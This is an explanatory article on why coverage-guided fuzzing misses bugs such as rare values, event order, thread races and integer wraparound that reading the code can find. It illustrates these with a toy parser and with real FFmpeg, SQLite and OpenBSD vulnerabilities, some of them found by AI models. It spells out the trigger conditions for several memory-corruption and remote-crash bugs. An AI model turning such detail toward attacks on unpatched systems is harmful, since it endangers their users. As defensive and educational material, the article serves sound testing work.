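# Software bugs that testing misses and code reading finds

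## What must happen for a test to catch a bug?

A software bug is a mistake in a program's code that makes the program do something its makers did not want. Programmers look for bugs by running the program and watching for unwanted behavior, or by reading the source code to find the mistake itself. Machines can run programs day and night, as Google's OSS-Fuzz service does for more than 1,300 open-source projects. Yet GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes serious bugs that remained in some of those projects for years until a researcher audited them.

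Testing textbooks split "bug" into three terms. *Faults, Errors, Failures* (Praphamontripong, 2026), a set of University of Virginia course slides, defines a fault as a defect in the source code, an error as the wrong internal state that arises when the fault runs, and a failure as wrong behaviour visible from the outside. Tests catch failures, so a fault that never causes one stays in the program and every test passes.

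### A ten-line parser with four bugs

A parser is code that turns raw bytes into something the rest of a program can use. The parser below is an invented example. A scale on a packing line weighs an item on its tray and sends a message, which the function uses to work out how many such items should go into one crate. The first byte of the message gives the kind of item (F for fragile), and the next four give the weight in milligrams, including the tray. A message longer than 5,000 bytes also contains a log of the scale's faults, and the last byte of the message is a fault code. If the function returns a negative number, there is nothing to pack.

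```c
 1  int items_per_crate(const uint8_t *msg, size_t len) {
 2    if (len < 5) return -1;               // too short
 3    if (len > 5000) log_fault(msg[len]);  // code is the last byte
 4    int64_t weight = read32(msg + 1);     // item plus tray
 5    int64_t limit = 25000000;             // a crate carries 20 kg
 6    int fit = limit / (weight - 350000);  // a tray weighs 350 g
 7    if (fit > 12) fit = 12;               // a crate has 12 slots
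 8    if (msg[0] != 'F') fit = fit / 2;     // fragile: half as many
 9    return fit;
10  }
```

The text after the two slashes is a comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The helper `read32` turns four bytes into one number.

Line 3 contains the *fault-code bug*. Programmers count positions from zero, so the last byte is `msg[len - 1]`, and `msg[len]` lies one byte past the end of the message. The *crate-limit bug* is on line 5, where somebody typed 25 million milligrams (25 kilograms) for a crate that carries 20 kilograms. The *empty-tray bug* on line 6 makes the program divide by zero whenever an empty tray passes over the scale. The *fragile-item bug* on line 8 reverses the packing rule, so the program halves the count for everything except fragile items.

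### How a fuzzer runs the program

Coverage-guided fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs and keeping the ones that execute new code. It starts with a harness, a small program that hands the fuzzer's bytes to the code under test. For the parser, in the form that LLVM's *libFuzzer* (the manual of one widely used fuzzer) prescribes, three lines will do:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
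  items_per_crate(data, size);  return 0;
}
```

The programmer then gives the fuzzer some seed inputs, here perhaps a dozen recorded messages from the scale. A fuzzer can start without seeds, but it makes slower progress if the code expects structured input.

The fuzzer then mutates an input by making small changes to it. According to *The afl-fuzz approach*, AFL++ flips bits, adds or subtracts small integers, deletes and duplicates blocks, splices two inputs together and overwrites fields with numbers from a list of "interesting" values. It runs the program on each result, ideally more than 500 times a second.

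Most mutated inputs are useless, so the fuzzer usually decides which to keep by edge coverage. A basic block is a stretch of code that runs straight through from top to bottom, and an edge is a jump from one block to another. Line 7 of the parser creates two edges, one into `fit = 12` and one past it. When the compiler builds the program for fuzzing, it adds a few instructions at each branch that record the jump in a table. If an input takes an edge that no earlier input took, the fuzzer saves it and mutates it further. It discards the others, even if they took known edges in a new order.

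LLVM's manual shows how much coverage feedback helps with a toy program that crashes only on input beginning with "HI!" and checks those three characters one at a time. Blind guessing would hit the right three bytes about once in 16.8 million tries. With coverage feedback, each correct character reaches a new edge, so the fuzzer can keep a partly correct input and build on it. In the manual's log, the fuzzer finds new coverage at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696, and triggers the crash after run 1,832. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* compares several ways of steering a fuzzer on a real program, the file-patching tool GNU patch, all starting from the same dummy text file. Blind fuzzing reached 265 edges, while fuzzing steered by edge coverage reached 2,070. The document is old and this is only one program, but the gap is very wide.

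None of this finds a bug unless something goes visibly wrong, and many faults are silent. When line 3 reads one byte too far, that byte usually belongs to another part of the program, and the parser carries on with it. Sanitizers are instrumentation that turns such silent faults into visible crashes. The best known, described in LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, checks memory accesses as the program runs and stops it at the first access that is out of bounds or touches memory the program has already freed. It typically halves the program's speed, but it raises practically no false alarms. Other sanitizers detect undefined arithmetic, the use of uninitialised memory and threads that interfere with each other.

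The last step is the crash report. AddressSanitizer prints the kind of error and the line of code where it happened, and the fuzzer saves the input that caused the crash to a file so that a programmer can replay it. The OSS-Fuzz service also checks whether the bug is a duplicate, shrinks the input, narrows down which code change introduced the problem and files a report with the developers, according to Ding and Le Goues in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*.

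### Symbolic execution and semantic reading

Symbolic execution runs a program on unknowns instead of concrete values and solves for inputs that follow a chosen path. Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, date it to the mid-1970s. In the parser, the weight would be a symbol, *w*. At each `if`, the engine splits the run in two and records what must be true of the input on each branch. At line 6, a constraint solver can check whether any *w* on this path makes *w* − 350,000 equal to zero. It finds 350,000, which exposes the empty-tray bug without guessing. However, the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the program, a problem called path explosion.

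Semantic reading means working out from source code, without running it or simulating a run, what a program is meant to do and where it fails to do it. The reader of line 5 sees a crate that carries 20 kilograms next to a number that stands for 25, and questions the mismatch.

### The four conditions

The idea of breaking detection into separate steps is decades old. Voas (1990), in *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis*, looked for the places in a program where faults "can easily hide". The method injects faults and alters data while the program runs, then estimates how often the change makes a difference. It needs no specification of what the program should do. Voas (1992), in *PIE*, described detection using three probabilities for each part of a program: that the part executes, that it affects the data, and that the affected data changes the output.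 Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, also trace these steps to Morell and Offutt, and credit Li and Offutt with adding a fourth, whether the test checks the part of the result that is wrong. Ammann and Offutt's textbook, *Introduction to Software Testing* (2016), teaches all four under the names reachability, infection, propagation and revealability.

For a test to catch a bug, the faulty code must be *reached*, the fault must be *triggered*, the wrong state must *spread* to somewhere observable, and an oracle must *detect* it. An oracle is whatever determines that a run went wrong, such as a crash, a failed check, or a comparison with a known answer. Each of the parser's bugs escapes testing at a different one of these steps. The discussion below treats each bug as though the other three were already fixed.

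A test must reach the buggy code to catch the bug. AddressSanitizer would catch the fault-code bug by stopping the program the first time the call on line 3 ran. But the call runs only for messages longer than 5,000 bytes, and libFuzzer, started without seeds or a length setting, generates nothing over 4,096 bytes, so it would never make the call however long it ran.

**The test must trigger the bug.** Line 6 runs on every message of reasonable length, but it misbehaves for only one of the 4,294,967,296 weights that four bytes can express. A fuzzer that drew 500 random weights a second would need about a hundred days on average to hit that one. A lucky seed could shorten the search a great deal. For example, if a recorded message shows a tray with only a few crumbs on it, subtracting a small integer from its weight may be enough. Edge coverage gives little help, because the code takes the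 same jumps for a weight one milligram above the empty tray's as for a weight one kilogram above it.

**Spread.** For a sturdy one-kilogram item, line 6 computes that 25 fit when the right number is 20, so the program's state is now wrong. Line 7 then cuts the number to 12, as it would have cut 20, so the final answer is correct. The same happens for any item lighter than 1.6 kilograms, and even a tester who knew the correct answer for every one of them would see nothing wrong. A four-kilogram item exposes the bug because the parser returns 6 instead of 5. Praphamontripong's slides make the same point with a function that counts the zeros in a list but starts at the second entry. It returns the right count for 4, 6, 0 but the wrong one for 0, 4, 6.

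**Noticed.** The fragile-item bug easily meets the first three conditions. Nearly any ordinary message will trigger it. For a one-kilogram fragile item, the function returns 12 to a crate when the rule says 6. But the harness's second line calls the parser and ignores the result. Even if the harness kept the result, it would have nothing to compare it with, because nobody has given the fuzzer the packing rules.

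The fuzzer's own oracles are generic. AFL++ counts a run as a crash if the program receives a fatal signal and as a hang if it takes too long, and the sanitizers add their checks. The bugs that fuzzers find reflect this. Ding and Le Goues sorted 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found in 316 projects, and six kinds of fault made up 52% of them. These included timeouts, running out of memory and stack overflows, which are unwelcome in almost any program. The clearest exception was the assertion violation, with 1,693 cases, where the developers had written the check themselves. An assertion on the parser's result could catch the fragile-item bug too, but someone would have to know the rule and write it into the check.

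Even a good oracle can be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* defines an oracle as a tool that helps someone decide whether a program passed, and warns that it can lead them to miss a bug or report one that isn't there. Where no automatic oracle exists, a person has to judge each result, which no one can do at 500 runs a second. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats this as a bottleneck for test automation in general.

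Du and colleagues measured how often each hurdle stops a fault by planting 43,577 small faults, called mutations, in ten Java projects and following 1.1 million test runs that executed them. The planted fault produced a wrong state in 64.3% to 94.1% of those runs, depending on the project. Once the state was wrong, it stayed wrong until the end of the test in 84.9% to 92.6% of cases. The last step varied far more. In nine projects, a wrong state that lasted to the end made the test fail 60.3% to 95.2% of the time. In the tenth, jline-reader, a wrong state lasted to the end in about 75% of all runs, but only 22% of runs failed. Overall, the paper's diagrams show that between 22% and 67% of the runs that executed a fault ended in a failing test.

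Those figures probably overstate how well testing finds bugs. Mutations are crude, and many make the program throw an exception immediately. A fault that has survived years of fuzzing is likely to be subtler than a flipped comparison. The tests were also the developers' own and included expected answers, which the parser's harness lacks.

### What full coverage settles

Developers often judge a test suite by line coverage, the share of code lines that ran at least once. This helps them find code that nobody tests. But a single ordinary message runs nearly every line of the parser, and line 3 counts as covered even though the call at its end never happened. Edge coverage is stricter and would show that the jump was never taken.

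Suppose a tester sets out to cover every edge. Four messages are enough: one of three bytes, one for a sturdy one-kilogram item, one for a fragile four-kilogram item and one that is 6,000 bytes long. Together they run every line and take every `if` both ways, so coverage is 100%. AddressSanitizer catches the fault-code bug on the long message, but the other three bugs remain. The parser gives 6 for both the sturdy item and the fragile one, when the right answers are 12 and 2.

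Coverage is at best evidence about the first condition and provides almost none about the other three. In an example from GitHub's article, a fuzzer ran one function in a small web server 1,910 times without a failure, even though the function divides by zero when a field in the request is exactly 4,312.

### What a reader needs instead

The article calls that division by zero obvious, and it is obvious to a person looking at the line. A reader does not need to find the input that triggers it, and does not need the wrong value to survive until the end of the run or an oracle to detect it. A reader could suspect all four of the parser's bugs from the code alone: an index that runs one too far, an unchecked divisor, and a constant and a comparison that each disagree with the comment beside them.

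Someone reading the code needs a correct idea of what it is for. The comment on line 5 and the number next to it can't both be right, but nothing in the ten lines shows which is wrong. Maybe the company bought stronger crates last spring, and somebody updated the number but forgot the comment. In that case, reporting the crate limit as a bug would be a false alarm. Reporting the empty tray could be a false alarm too, since another part of the system may filter out such messages before they reach the parser. Unlike an AddressSanitizer report, a reader's suspicion doesn't come with an input that anybody can replay. And without the comment on line 5, 25 million would look correct.

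## Why can a faulty line run millions of times without failing?

The parser's division runs on every message of normal length and fails for one weight in four billion. Many successful runs are weak evidence that a line like this is correct, because they may never have included the value, order of events or timing that makes it fail.

### The odds of hitting one value

The web server function in GitHub's article survived 1,910 runs, and it is simple enough to calculate how likely that was. The function divides the length of a request by 4,312 minus the request's padding, a number that the sender chooses. Suppose the padding is a 16-bit field, which can hold 65,536 different values, and the fuzzer picks among them at random. The chance that at least one of 1,910 runs hits 4,312 is

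1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^1,910 ≈ 0.029,

or about 3%. The fuzzer would need some 45,000 runs for an even chance and 196,000 for a 95% chance. If the field has 32 bits, 1,910 runs give about one chance in 2.2 million.

Real fuzzers don't pick numbers uniformly, and their lists of "interesting" numbers are unlikely to include 4,312. Still, at 500 runs a second, 1,910 runs take about four seconds and 196,000 take less than seven minutes, so a fuzzer could find the 16-bit version of this bug by luck if it kept choosing new paddings. But nothing steers it toward new paddings, because every padding takes the same jumps through the code.

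### The slice that looked like no slice

FFmpeg is a library for encoding and decoding video, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. It is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a bug in its decoder for H.264, a very common video format.

H.264 divides each frame into macroblocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups them into slices. To smooth the edges between macroblocks, the decoder sometimes needs the pixels of a neighbour, but only if the neighbour belongs to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table with the slice number of every macroblock. In simplified form:

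```c
uint16_t owner[ROWS * (WIDTH + 1)];   // one spare entry per row
memset(owner, -1, sizeof owner);      // every entry becomes 65535
int slice = 0;                        // goes up by 1 per slice, no limit
...
if (owner[left] == slice) use_pixels(left);
```

The call to `memset` sets every bit in the table to 1, so each 16-bit entry holds 65,535. That number is a sentinel, an ordinary value reserved for a special meaning, here "no slice owns this position". The spare entries never belong to a real macroblock, so they keep the sentinel. The decoder reads them when it looks for the left neighbour of the first macroblock in a row.

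For slice 7 or slice 700, the comparison with a spare entry correctly fails. But the code sets no upper limit on the 32-bit slice counter, and at slice 65,535 the counter equals the sentinel. The comparison then succeeds, so the decoder treats a nonexistent macroblock as a neighbour and writes outside its buffer. FFmpeg's *Commit graph*, the project's public list of changes, describes two separate checks that should have prevented the write. Both rely on the same table, so this one collision makes both ineffective.

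AddressSanitizer would stop the program at that write, and the decoder reaches the comparison all the time. Only a frame with 65,536 slices was missing, and frames in real video use a handful. If no macroblock belongs to two slices, such a frame needs at least 65,536 macroblocks, the number in a picture of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels.

Carlini and colleagues trace the sentinel to the 2003 commit that introduced the H.264 decoder. It became a vulnerability in 2010, when a developer reorganised the code. Fuzzers and human reviewers then missed it for 16 years. Claude Mythos Preview, a language model made by Anthropic, found it in early 2026. The search took several hundred runs over FFmpeg's code, cost roughly ten thousand dollars, and found other bugs too. The fix, which Carlini wrote and FFmpeg adopted in March 2026, rejects any slice number of 65,535 or more. Fuzzing was still finding other bugs,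 and FFmpeg's list credits it with ten other fixes between 6 and 15 March alone.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the model, adds that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times. Anthropic doesn't identify the line or explain how it got the count. Five million runs can also be a weak test. A high-definition frame contains 8,160 macroblocks, so a line that runs once per macroblock reaches five million runs after about 613 frames, or 25 seconds of video. If each of those frames had only a few slices, the runs tested the same few slice numbers over and over.

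### Why coverage gives no hint of progress

A fuzzer found the bug in LLVM's "HI!" program quickly because each correct character led it to a new edge in the code. To reach 65,536 slices the same way, it would need a signal of progress at 1,000 slices and again at 10,000.

AFL, the fuzzer from which AFL++ descends, records only roughly how often each edge runs. According to AFL++'s whitepaper, it sorts the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It saves an input when the count for some edge lands in a bucket that no earlier input reached. AFL may therefore save a frame with 128 slices, but 200 slices and 65,000 fall in the same bucket. Reaching 65,536 slices from 128 takes nine doublings, and AFL would not save an input for any of them based on that count.

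The counter also adds up hits across the whole run. A video of 200 frames with one slice each therefore puts the slice-reading code in the same bucket as a single frame with 200 slices, though only the second is closer to triggering the bug.

Several other features of AFL's design push it towards short inputs:

- For each edge, it favours the input with the best combination of speed and small size. It skips the others 75% to 99% of the time, depending on what else is waiting.
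- It trims saved files by deleting blocks of data as long as the coverage record stays the same. It could cut a frame of 200 slices back to 128 that way.
- By default it abandons any run that takes more than about five times as long as the runs it timed at the start. A frame with tens of thousands of slices could well exceed that, if a limit on input size hadn't already excluded it.

These choices are sensible because a small, fast file can trigger most of the bugs that a large, slow one can, and a fuzzer that spends its time on large files finds fewer bugs.

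### A column numbered minus one

A rare value can be a small number. Google Project Zero (2024) reported a bug in the database engine SQLite that was triggered by the number −1. Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google's security researchers and Google DeepMind, found it using Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory bug in widely used software. Models have since improved so much that the case is mainly of historical interest, but the team also tested whether a fuzzer could find the same bug.

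When SQLite plans a query, it records which column each condition applies to. Columns are numbered from zero, and −1 means the row number. Every function that reads this field has to allow for −1, but the one that handles `generate_series`, a built-in table that produces a run of numbers, did not. It subtracted 1, got −2, and used that as an array index, so it wrote to memory in front of the array.

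The existing fuzzing setups could not have found the bug, because OSS-Fuzz's harness left `generate_series` out of the build and another harness contained an older version of the function without the bug. The Project Zero team then ran AFL on a build that contained the bug, after checking that `generate_series` and `rowid` both appeared in the seed inputs. AFL did not find the bug in 150 CPU-hours. The researchers also tried adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary, and concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from an input very close to the crashing query.

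A fuzzer may have saved one query that reads from `generate_series` and another that requests a row number in some other table. The fault appears only when a single query does both, and there is no intermediate step that the fuzzer could save and build on. It has to splice the two queries together in the right place, and most random splices of SQL are invalid.

The researchers acknowledged the experiment's limits. AFL is poorly suited to a text language like SQL, and they thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably have done at least as well as their agent. SQLite's developers also fixed the bug before it reached an official release. The experiment shows that a fuzzer can miss such a bug for 150 hours, which is much weaker evidence than the FFmpeg bug's 16 years.

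### When the order matters

Ordinary events in an unusual order can trigger some faults, without any unusual value. FFmpeg's list of changes for March 2026 has two examples. The xxan video decoder handles a type of frame that builds on the previous one. If a video opened with such a frame, the decoder read memory that had not been initialized. The AV1 decoder should have dropped an unfinished frame when new headers arrived, but it didn't, so it could access memory outside an array.

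Edge coverage can detect some changes of order. If block C jumps straight to D in one run and D jumps straight to C in another, those are different edges. But GitHub describes a program that runs a series of plugins, each of which changes shared data. Suppose a loop, L, calls plugins A and B in turn:

| Order of events | Edges |
|---|---|
| L, A, L, B, L | LA, AL, LB, BL |
| L, B, L, A, L | LB, BL, LA, AL |

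Running A before B can cover the same edges, the same number of times, as running B before A. If the program fails only when B runs first, a fuzzer guided by edges and their counts gets no signal to try that order once it has tried the other.

*From Coverage to Causes* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) measures coverage for inputs that lead to bugs of this kind in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. One of these bugs appears only if a function calls itself so deeply that the engine recompiles it mid-run, and the engine then has to clean up its memory. A single shallow call covers all the same paths through the function.

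The researchers collected 160 JavaScript programs that trigger known vulnerabilities and about 3,000 harmless ones, then kept only the programs that added coverage. On average over ten attempts, they kept about 22% of the dangerous programs and 1,400, or nearly half, of the harmless ones.

That does not mean a fuzzer would miss 78% of the bugs, because a fuzzer reports any crash it triggers, whether or not the coverage is new. The result matters for near misses, inputs that are one or two changes away from a crash. These presumably look much like the dangerous programs, so the fuzzer would discard most of them. Part of the gap may also come from the samples, since people usually shorten a program that demonstrates a bug, and a short program covers less code.

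### When the timing matters

Many programs split their work among threads, which run at the same time and share memory. If two threads each add 1 to a shared count of crates, and both read 41 before either writes, both write 42 and the count is one short. This is called a race, because the result depends on which thread gets there first. Two threads that take only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

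The operating system decides how threads interleave on each run, and the fuzzer's input doesn't control it. If an input crashes the program under one schedule in a thousand, the fuzzer will usually run it once, get a normal result with no new coverage, and discard it. If the crash does happen, replaying the saved file will probably not reproduce it.

FFmpeg's H.264 decoder, which can work on several slices at once, has had this problem too. Niedermayer (2015), in *avcodec/h264*, fixed a race in which one slice overwrote data belonging to the next. The bug report described an intermittent crash on a file named `fuzz2.264`. The name suggests that a fuzzer made the file, so fuzzing does sometimes trigger such a race by chance. Two months earlier, Niedermayer (2015), in *avcodec/h264_slice*, had fixed another possible race in the same decoder.

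A failure can also depend on both order and timing. FFmpeg's *Commit graph* lists a February 2026 fix for a decoder of VP9, another video format. The decoder accessed memory outside an array when the picture size changed partway through a video while several threads were decoding slices.

Good fuzzing practice makes races even harder to find. LLVM's manual advises that a harness should be as deterministic as possible and wait for all its threads to finish. Otherwise the same input could produce different coverage each time, and the fuzzer would make poor choices. The simplest way to follow that advice is to run the decoder on one thread, where this kind of race cannot happen.

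### Which remedies would have worked?

Fuzzer developers have built extra forms of guidance to address these blind spots. Comparison tracing records the two numbers in each comparison so the fuzzer can try to make them match. A value profile counts some new pairs of compared numbers as new coverage. Context-sensitive coverage records each edge together with some of what ran before it.

| Bug | Comparison tracing | Value profile | Context-sensitive coverage |
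|---|---|---|---|
| Web server division | No | Yes, with division tracing | No |
| FFmpeg slice collision | No | Probably not | No |
| SQLite row number | No | No | Probably not |
| Plugins in the wrong order | No | No | Sometimes |
| Thread race | No | No | No |

The verdicts on the division in the first two columns come from GitHub. The other entries are inferred from how each option works, and an experiment could prove them wrong.

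**Comparison tracing** works well for fixed values that appear directly in the input. If a program compares four bytes of a file with a secret number, the fuzzer records the number and copies it into the file. The web server never compares the padding with anything, so there is nothing to trace. FFmpeg does compare the slice number with 65,535, but the decoder gets the slice number by counting, so the file has no bytes for the fuzzer to overwrite. SQLite's −1 isn't in the input either, because it comes from the word `rowid` in the query.

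A value profile looks more promising for FFmpeg. LLVM's version records where in the code a comparison happens and how many bits differ between the two values, and it counts each new combination as new coverage. The sentinel is sixteen 1s in binary and slice 127 is seven 1s, so they differ in nine bits. Slice 255 differs in eight, slice 511 in seven, and so on down to zero at slice 65,535. This gives a fuzzer steps to follow, as in the "HI!" program, although each step requires twice as many slices as the last.

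However, the same comparison also handles real neighbours. When slice 128 starts next to slice 127, the two numbers differ in all eight bits. Slices 3 and 4 differ in three bits, and slices 1 and 2 in two. After a few hundred short slices, the fuzzer has recorded every small difference at that spot in the code, and the rest of the ladder disappears. The ladder might survive if the compiler produced a separate comparison for the row's first macroblock.

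For the web server, GitHub's solution is to have the compiler trace divisions as well as comparisons, and to turn on the value profile. However, according to LLVM, value profiles can halve the fuzzer's speed and make its collection of saved inputs several times larger.

AFL++ has two main forms of **context-sensitive coverage**. One records the chain of function calls that led to an edge. It wouldn't help with the plugins, because the loop calls A from the same place in either order. The other, N-gram coverage, records the last few locations. If it records two, the run B, L, A counts as new when the fuzzer has only run A before B. This works when little code runs between the two plugins. If a third plugin always runs between them, two locations aren't enough to reach back from one to the other.

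None of these options helps find races, because they all help the fuzzer choose inputs, and the thread schedule isn't an input. A thread sanitizer helps more because it can report that two threads accessed the same memory without synchronizing, even if the result happened to be correct that time. Both accesses still have to occur during the run, so a single-threaded harness gains nothing from it.

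GitHub also describes a remedy that could have caught the FFmpeg bug. A tester picks an important variable and divides its possible values into ranges, and the fuzzer counts each new range it reaches as new coverage. With a range for every doubling of the slice counter, a fuzzer would have kept gaining coverage past 128, provided that its size and time limits allowed such large frames. But tracking every variable this way would overwhelm the fuzzer, so someone has to choose which ones to track, and GitHub says that choice depends mostly on experience. Someone suspicious enough of the slice counter to choose it would probably have checked the size of the table too.

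## Which integer errors escape testing?

FFmpeg counted slices with a 32-bit number but recorded them in a 16-bit table. Such mismatches are one kind of integer error, and these errors arise because almost every whole number in a C program has a fixed size, usually 32 bits. When a result doesn't fit, C's rules depend on the number's type, and those rules largely determine whether a testing tool reports anything.

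### Four kinds of integer error

A signed 32-bit integer can hold values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. An unsigned one uses the same 32 bits for values from 0 to 4,294,967,295.

| Error | Example | Do sanitizers report it by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed overflow | 2,147,483,647 + 1 has no valid result | Yes |
| Unsigned wraparound | 3 − 5 = 4,294,967,294 | No |
| Truncation to a narrower type | 65,537 stored in 16 bits becomes 1 | No |
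| Comparison that fails far from the normal range | 3,000,000,000 − 0 reads as −1,294,967,296, so 3,000,000,000 counts as less than 0 | No |

According to GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow*, the C standard guarantees that unsigned arithmetic wraps around, with 0 following the largest value. Signed overflow is undefined, so the program may do anything, and it may misbehave before the overflow happens. A compiler may also assume that signed overflow never occurs and delete a check that a programmer wrote to catch it. Signed overflow can affect unsigned numbers too, because C usually widens 16-bit numbers to signed 32-bit ones before multiplying them. Multiplying two unsigned 16-bit values of 65,535 therefore usually causes a signed overflow.

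Truncation discards an integer's highest bits. FFmpeg's bug occurred one slice before truncation would have begun, because slice number 65,535 still fits in 16 bits. Slice 65,536 would have been stored in the table as 0, the number of the frame's first slice.

The parser from the packing line shows how wraparound can go unnoticed. It stores the weight as a signed 64-bit number. If it used an unsigned 32-bit number, a weight of 349,999 milligrams (a tray with a chip out of it) would make line 6 divide by 4,294,967,295 instead of −1. The function would then return 0 instead of the negative number that means "nothing to pack", and the program would keep running.

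### What the sanitizers check

AddressSanitizer checks memory accesses, not arithmetic. A companion tool, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, checks calculations as the program runs. By default, it checks for signed overflow and division by zero. It leaves out unsigned wraparound and truncation because both are legal C, although LLVM's *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer* documentation notes that they are often unintentional.

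Developers can switch on the extra checks, but correct programs often wrap numbers too. For example, the common loop `while (count--)` repeats something `count` times, subtracting 1 from an unsigned counter each time it tests its condition. The last test subtracts 1 from 0 and wraps to the highest possible value, which is harmless if nothing uses the counter afterwards. LLVM added an option to ignore this pattern and a few others because they trigger so many warnings about harmless code.

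A build file for OSS-Fuzz (Google, 2021) makes signed overflow stop the run, so the fuzzer can report it as a crash. Unsigned wraparound is only a coverage signal. The fuzzer can save an input that makes some arithmetic wrap for the first time, but the settings suppress the error message. The file's list of checks doesn't include truncation.

If the program later uses a wrapped number as an array index or a buffer size, AddressSanitizer will probably catch the bad memory access. If the number ends up as a price or an item count, nothing in the standard set-up will detect the error.

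Projects can choose stricter settings. For example, the OSS-Fuzz build script for libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, adds the checks for wraparound and truncation and makes the run stop whenever one fails.

### Many integer errors are easy to trigger

Fuzzers are good at testing extreme values. Debian's *config.h*, a copy of AFL++'s settings file, lists its "interesting" numbers. Apart from common buffer sizes, most of them lie at the edges of integer types: 127, 255, 32,767, 65,535, 65,536, 2,147,483,647 and −2,147,483,648. If a program reads a 32-bit length from a file and adds 1 to it, AFL++ will probably trigger the overflow quickly.

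Other overflows don't depend on one particular value. Google Autofuzz, a project that fuzzes open-source code, reported a signed overflow to the developers of FLAC, an audio compressor. FLAC had added −415,664,578 and −2,084,338,901. Their sum, about −2.5 billion, is too low for a signed 32-bit integer, as are the sums of many other pairs. The constraint solvers used in symbolic execution also handle such overflows well, since an overflow is a simple condition on a few numbers.

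Integer errors tend to escape testing when they occur only under an unlikely combination of conditions, with an enormous input, or after a very long run.

### A number below 1,000 and above 2,000

Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug was in how OpenBSD handles TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic as a stream of numbered bytes. Carlini and colleagues explain that it let an attacker crash a machine over the network.

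When some bytes get lost on the way, the receiving computer can send a selective acknowledgement, or SACK, which names a range of bytes that did arrive. The sender keeps a list of holes, the ranges still missing. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the other side has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, from 11 to 14. When a new SACK arrives, OpenBSD goes through the list and updates it:

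- It deletes a hole that the SACK covers completely. The SACK must start at or before the first byte of the hole.
- It adds a new hole at the end of the list if the SACK starts after the highest byte acknowledged so far.

OpenBSD adds a hole by attaching it to the last one in the list. If one SACK deleted the only hole and then added another, there would be nothing to attach the new hole to, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, would write to an invalid address and crash. This looks impossible, because a number would have to be both before the hole and after the highest acknowledged byte, which comes after the hole.

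The way OpenBSD compares byte numbers makes it possible. The numbers have 32 bits and start again from 0 after 4,294,967,295, so byte 5 can come later than byte 4,294,967,290. An ordinary less-than test would get that wrong. OpenBSD instead subtracts and looks at the sign, so that *a* counts as earlier than *b* when

`(int)(a - b) < 0`

In this example, 4,294,967,290 − 5 is 4,294,967,285, which is −11 as a signed 32-bit integer, so byte 4,294,967,290 correctly counts as earlier. The method works as long as the two numbers are within 2^31 of each other, which they always are in real traffic.

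However, OpenBSD checked only that the end of a SACK's range was plausible, and never checked the start. A start that is slightly too low does no harm, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. A start about 2^31 away does. Suppose the only hole starts at 1,000, the highest acknowledged byte is 2,000, and a SACK starts at 2^31 + 1,500, which is 2,147,485,148:

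| Comparison | Result in 32 bits | Read as signed | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the start below 1,000? 2,147,485,148 − 1,000 | 2,147,484,148 | −2,147,483,148 | Yes |
| Is 2,000 below the start? 2,000 − 2,147,485,148 | 2,147,484,148 | −2,147,483,148 | Yes |

So the kernel deletes the hole and then tries to add one.

With these numbers, 1,001 starting points pass both comparisons, from 2^31 + 1,000 to 2^31 + 2,000. A random 32-bit number would be one of them about once in 4.3 million tries. A fuzzer would probably find one more easily, because 2^31 + 1,500 differs from 1,500 in a single bit, and fuzzers flip bits constantly. The state of the connection may be a bigger obstacle. The crash requires an open connection with exactly one hole in its list, and a harness that sends single packets to a freshly started kernel never reaches that state. For programs like this, GitHub recommends snapshot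 fuzzing, which saves the program in an interesting state and restores it before each test, but somebody has to think of saving a state with one hole.

A wraparound check would not have helped. The subtraction is meant to wrap whenever *a* is the smaller number, so the check would also report many correct comparisons.

OpenBSD (2026) fixed the bug in March with two small changes. The kernel now ignores a SACK that starts before the oldest unacknowledged byte. This check uses the same subtraction as the others and works here because 2^31 + 1,500 counts as below 1,000. The kernel also checks that a last hole exists before attaching a new one. The programmer's comment beside that line reads "Last hole is p (and it's not NULL)", meaning that the list can't be empty at this point.

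Anyone reading the code could have questioned that comment, but for 27 years nobody did so successfully. Check Point Research published a security analysis of OpenBSD's list of holes, about a different flaw (CVE-2019-8460), and this bug still remained. Mythos Preview's search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings.

### An input of more than two gigabytes

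libxml2 used a signed 32-bit integer, `len`, to count the characters in a name. At the end of the name, it found the beginning again by stepping back `len` characters from its current position. After 2,147,483,648 characters, the count had overflowed to −2,147,483,648. Stepping back by a negative number means stepping forward, so the program looked for the name 2 GB beyond the place it had reached, and crashed.

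Maddie Stone, a researcher at Google Project Zero, reported the libxml2 bug in 2022 in GNOME's *[CVE-2022-40303] Integer overflow in xmlParseNameComplex*. The report gives the threshold as 2^32 characters, but its demonstration needed only 2^31, where a signed 32-bit count overflows. It warns that libxml2 uses signed 32-bit integers for sizes throughout its code and that "fuzzers won't trigger these edge cases". According to NVD's *CVE-2022-40303 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, several counters could overflow in this way.

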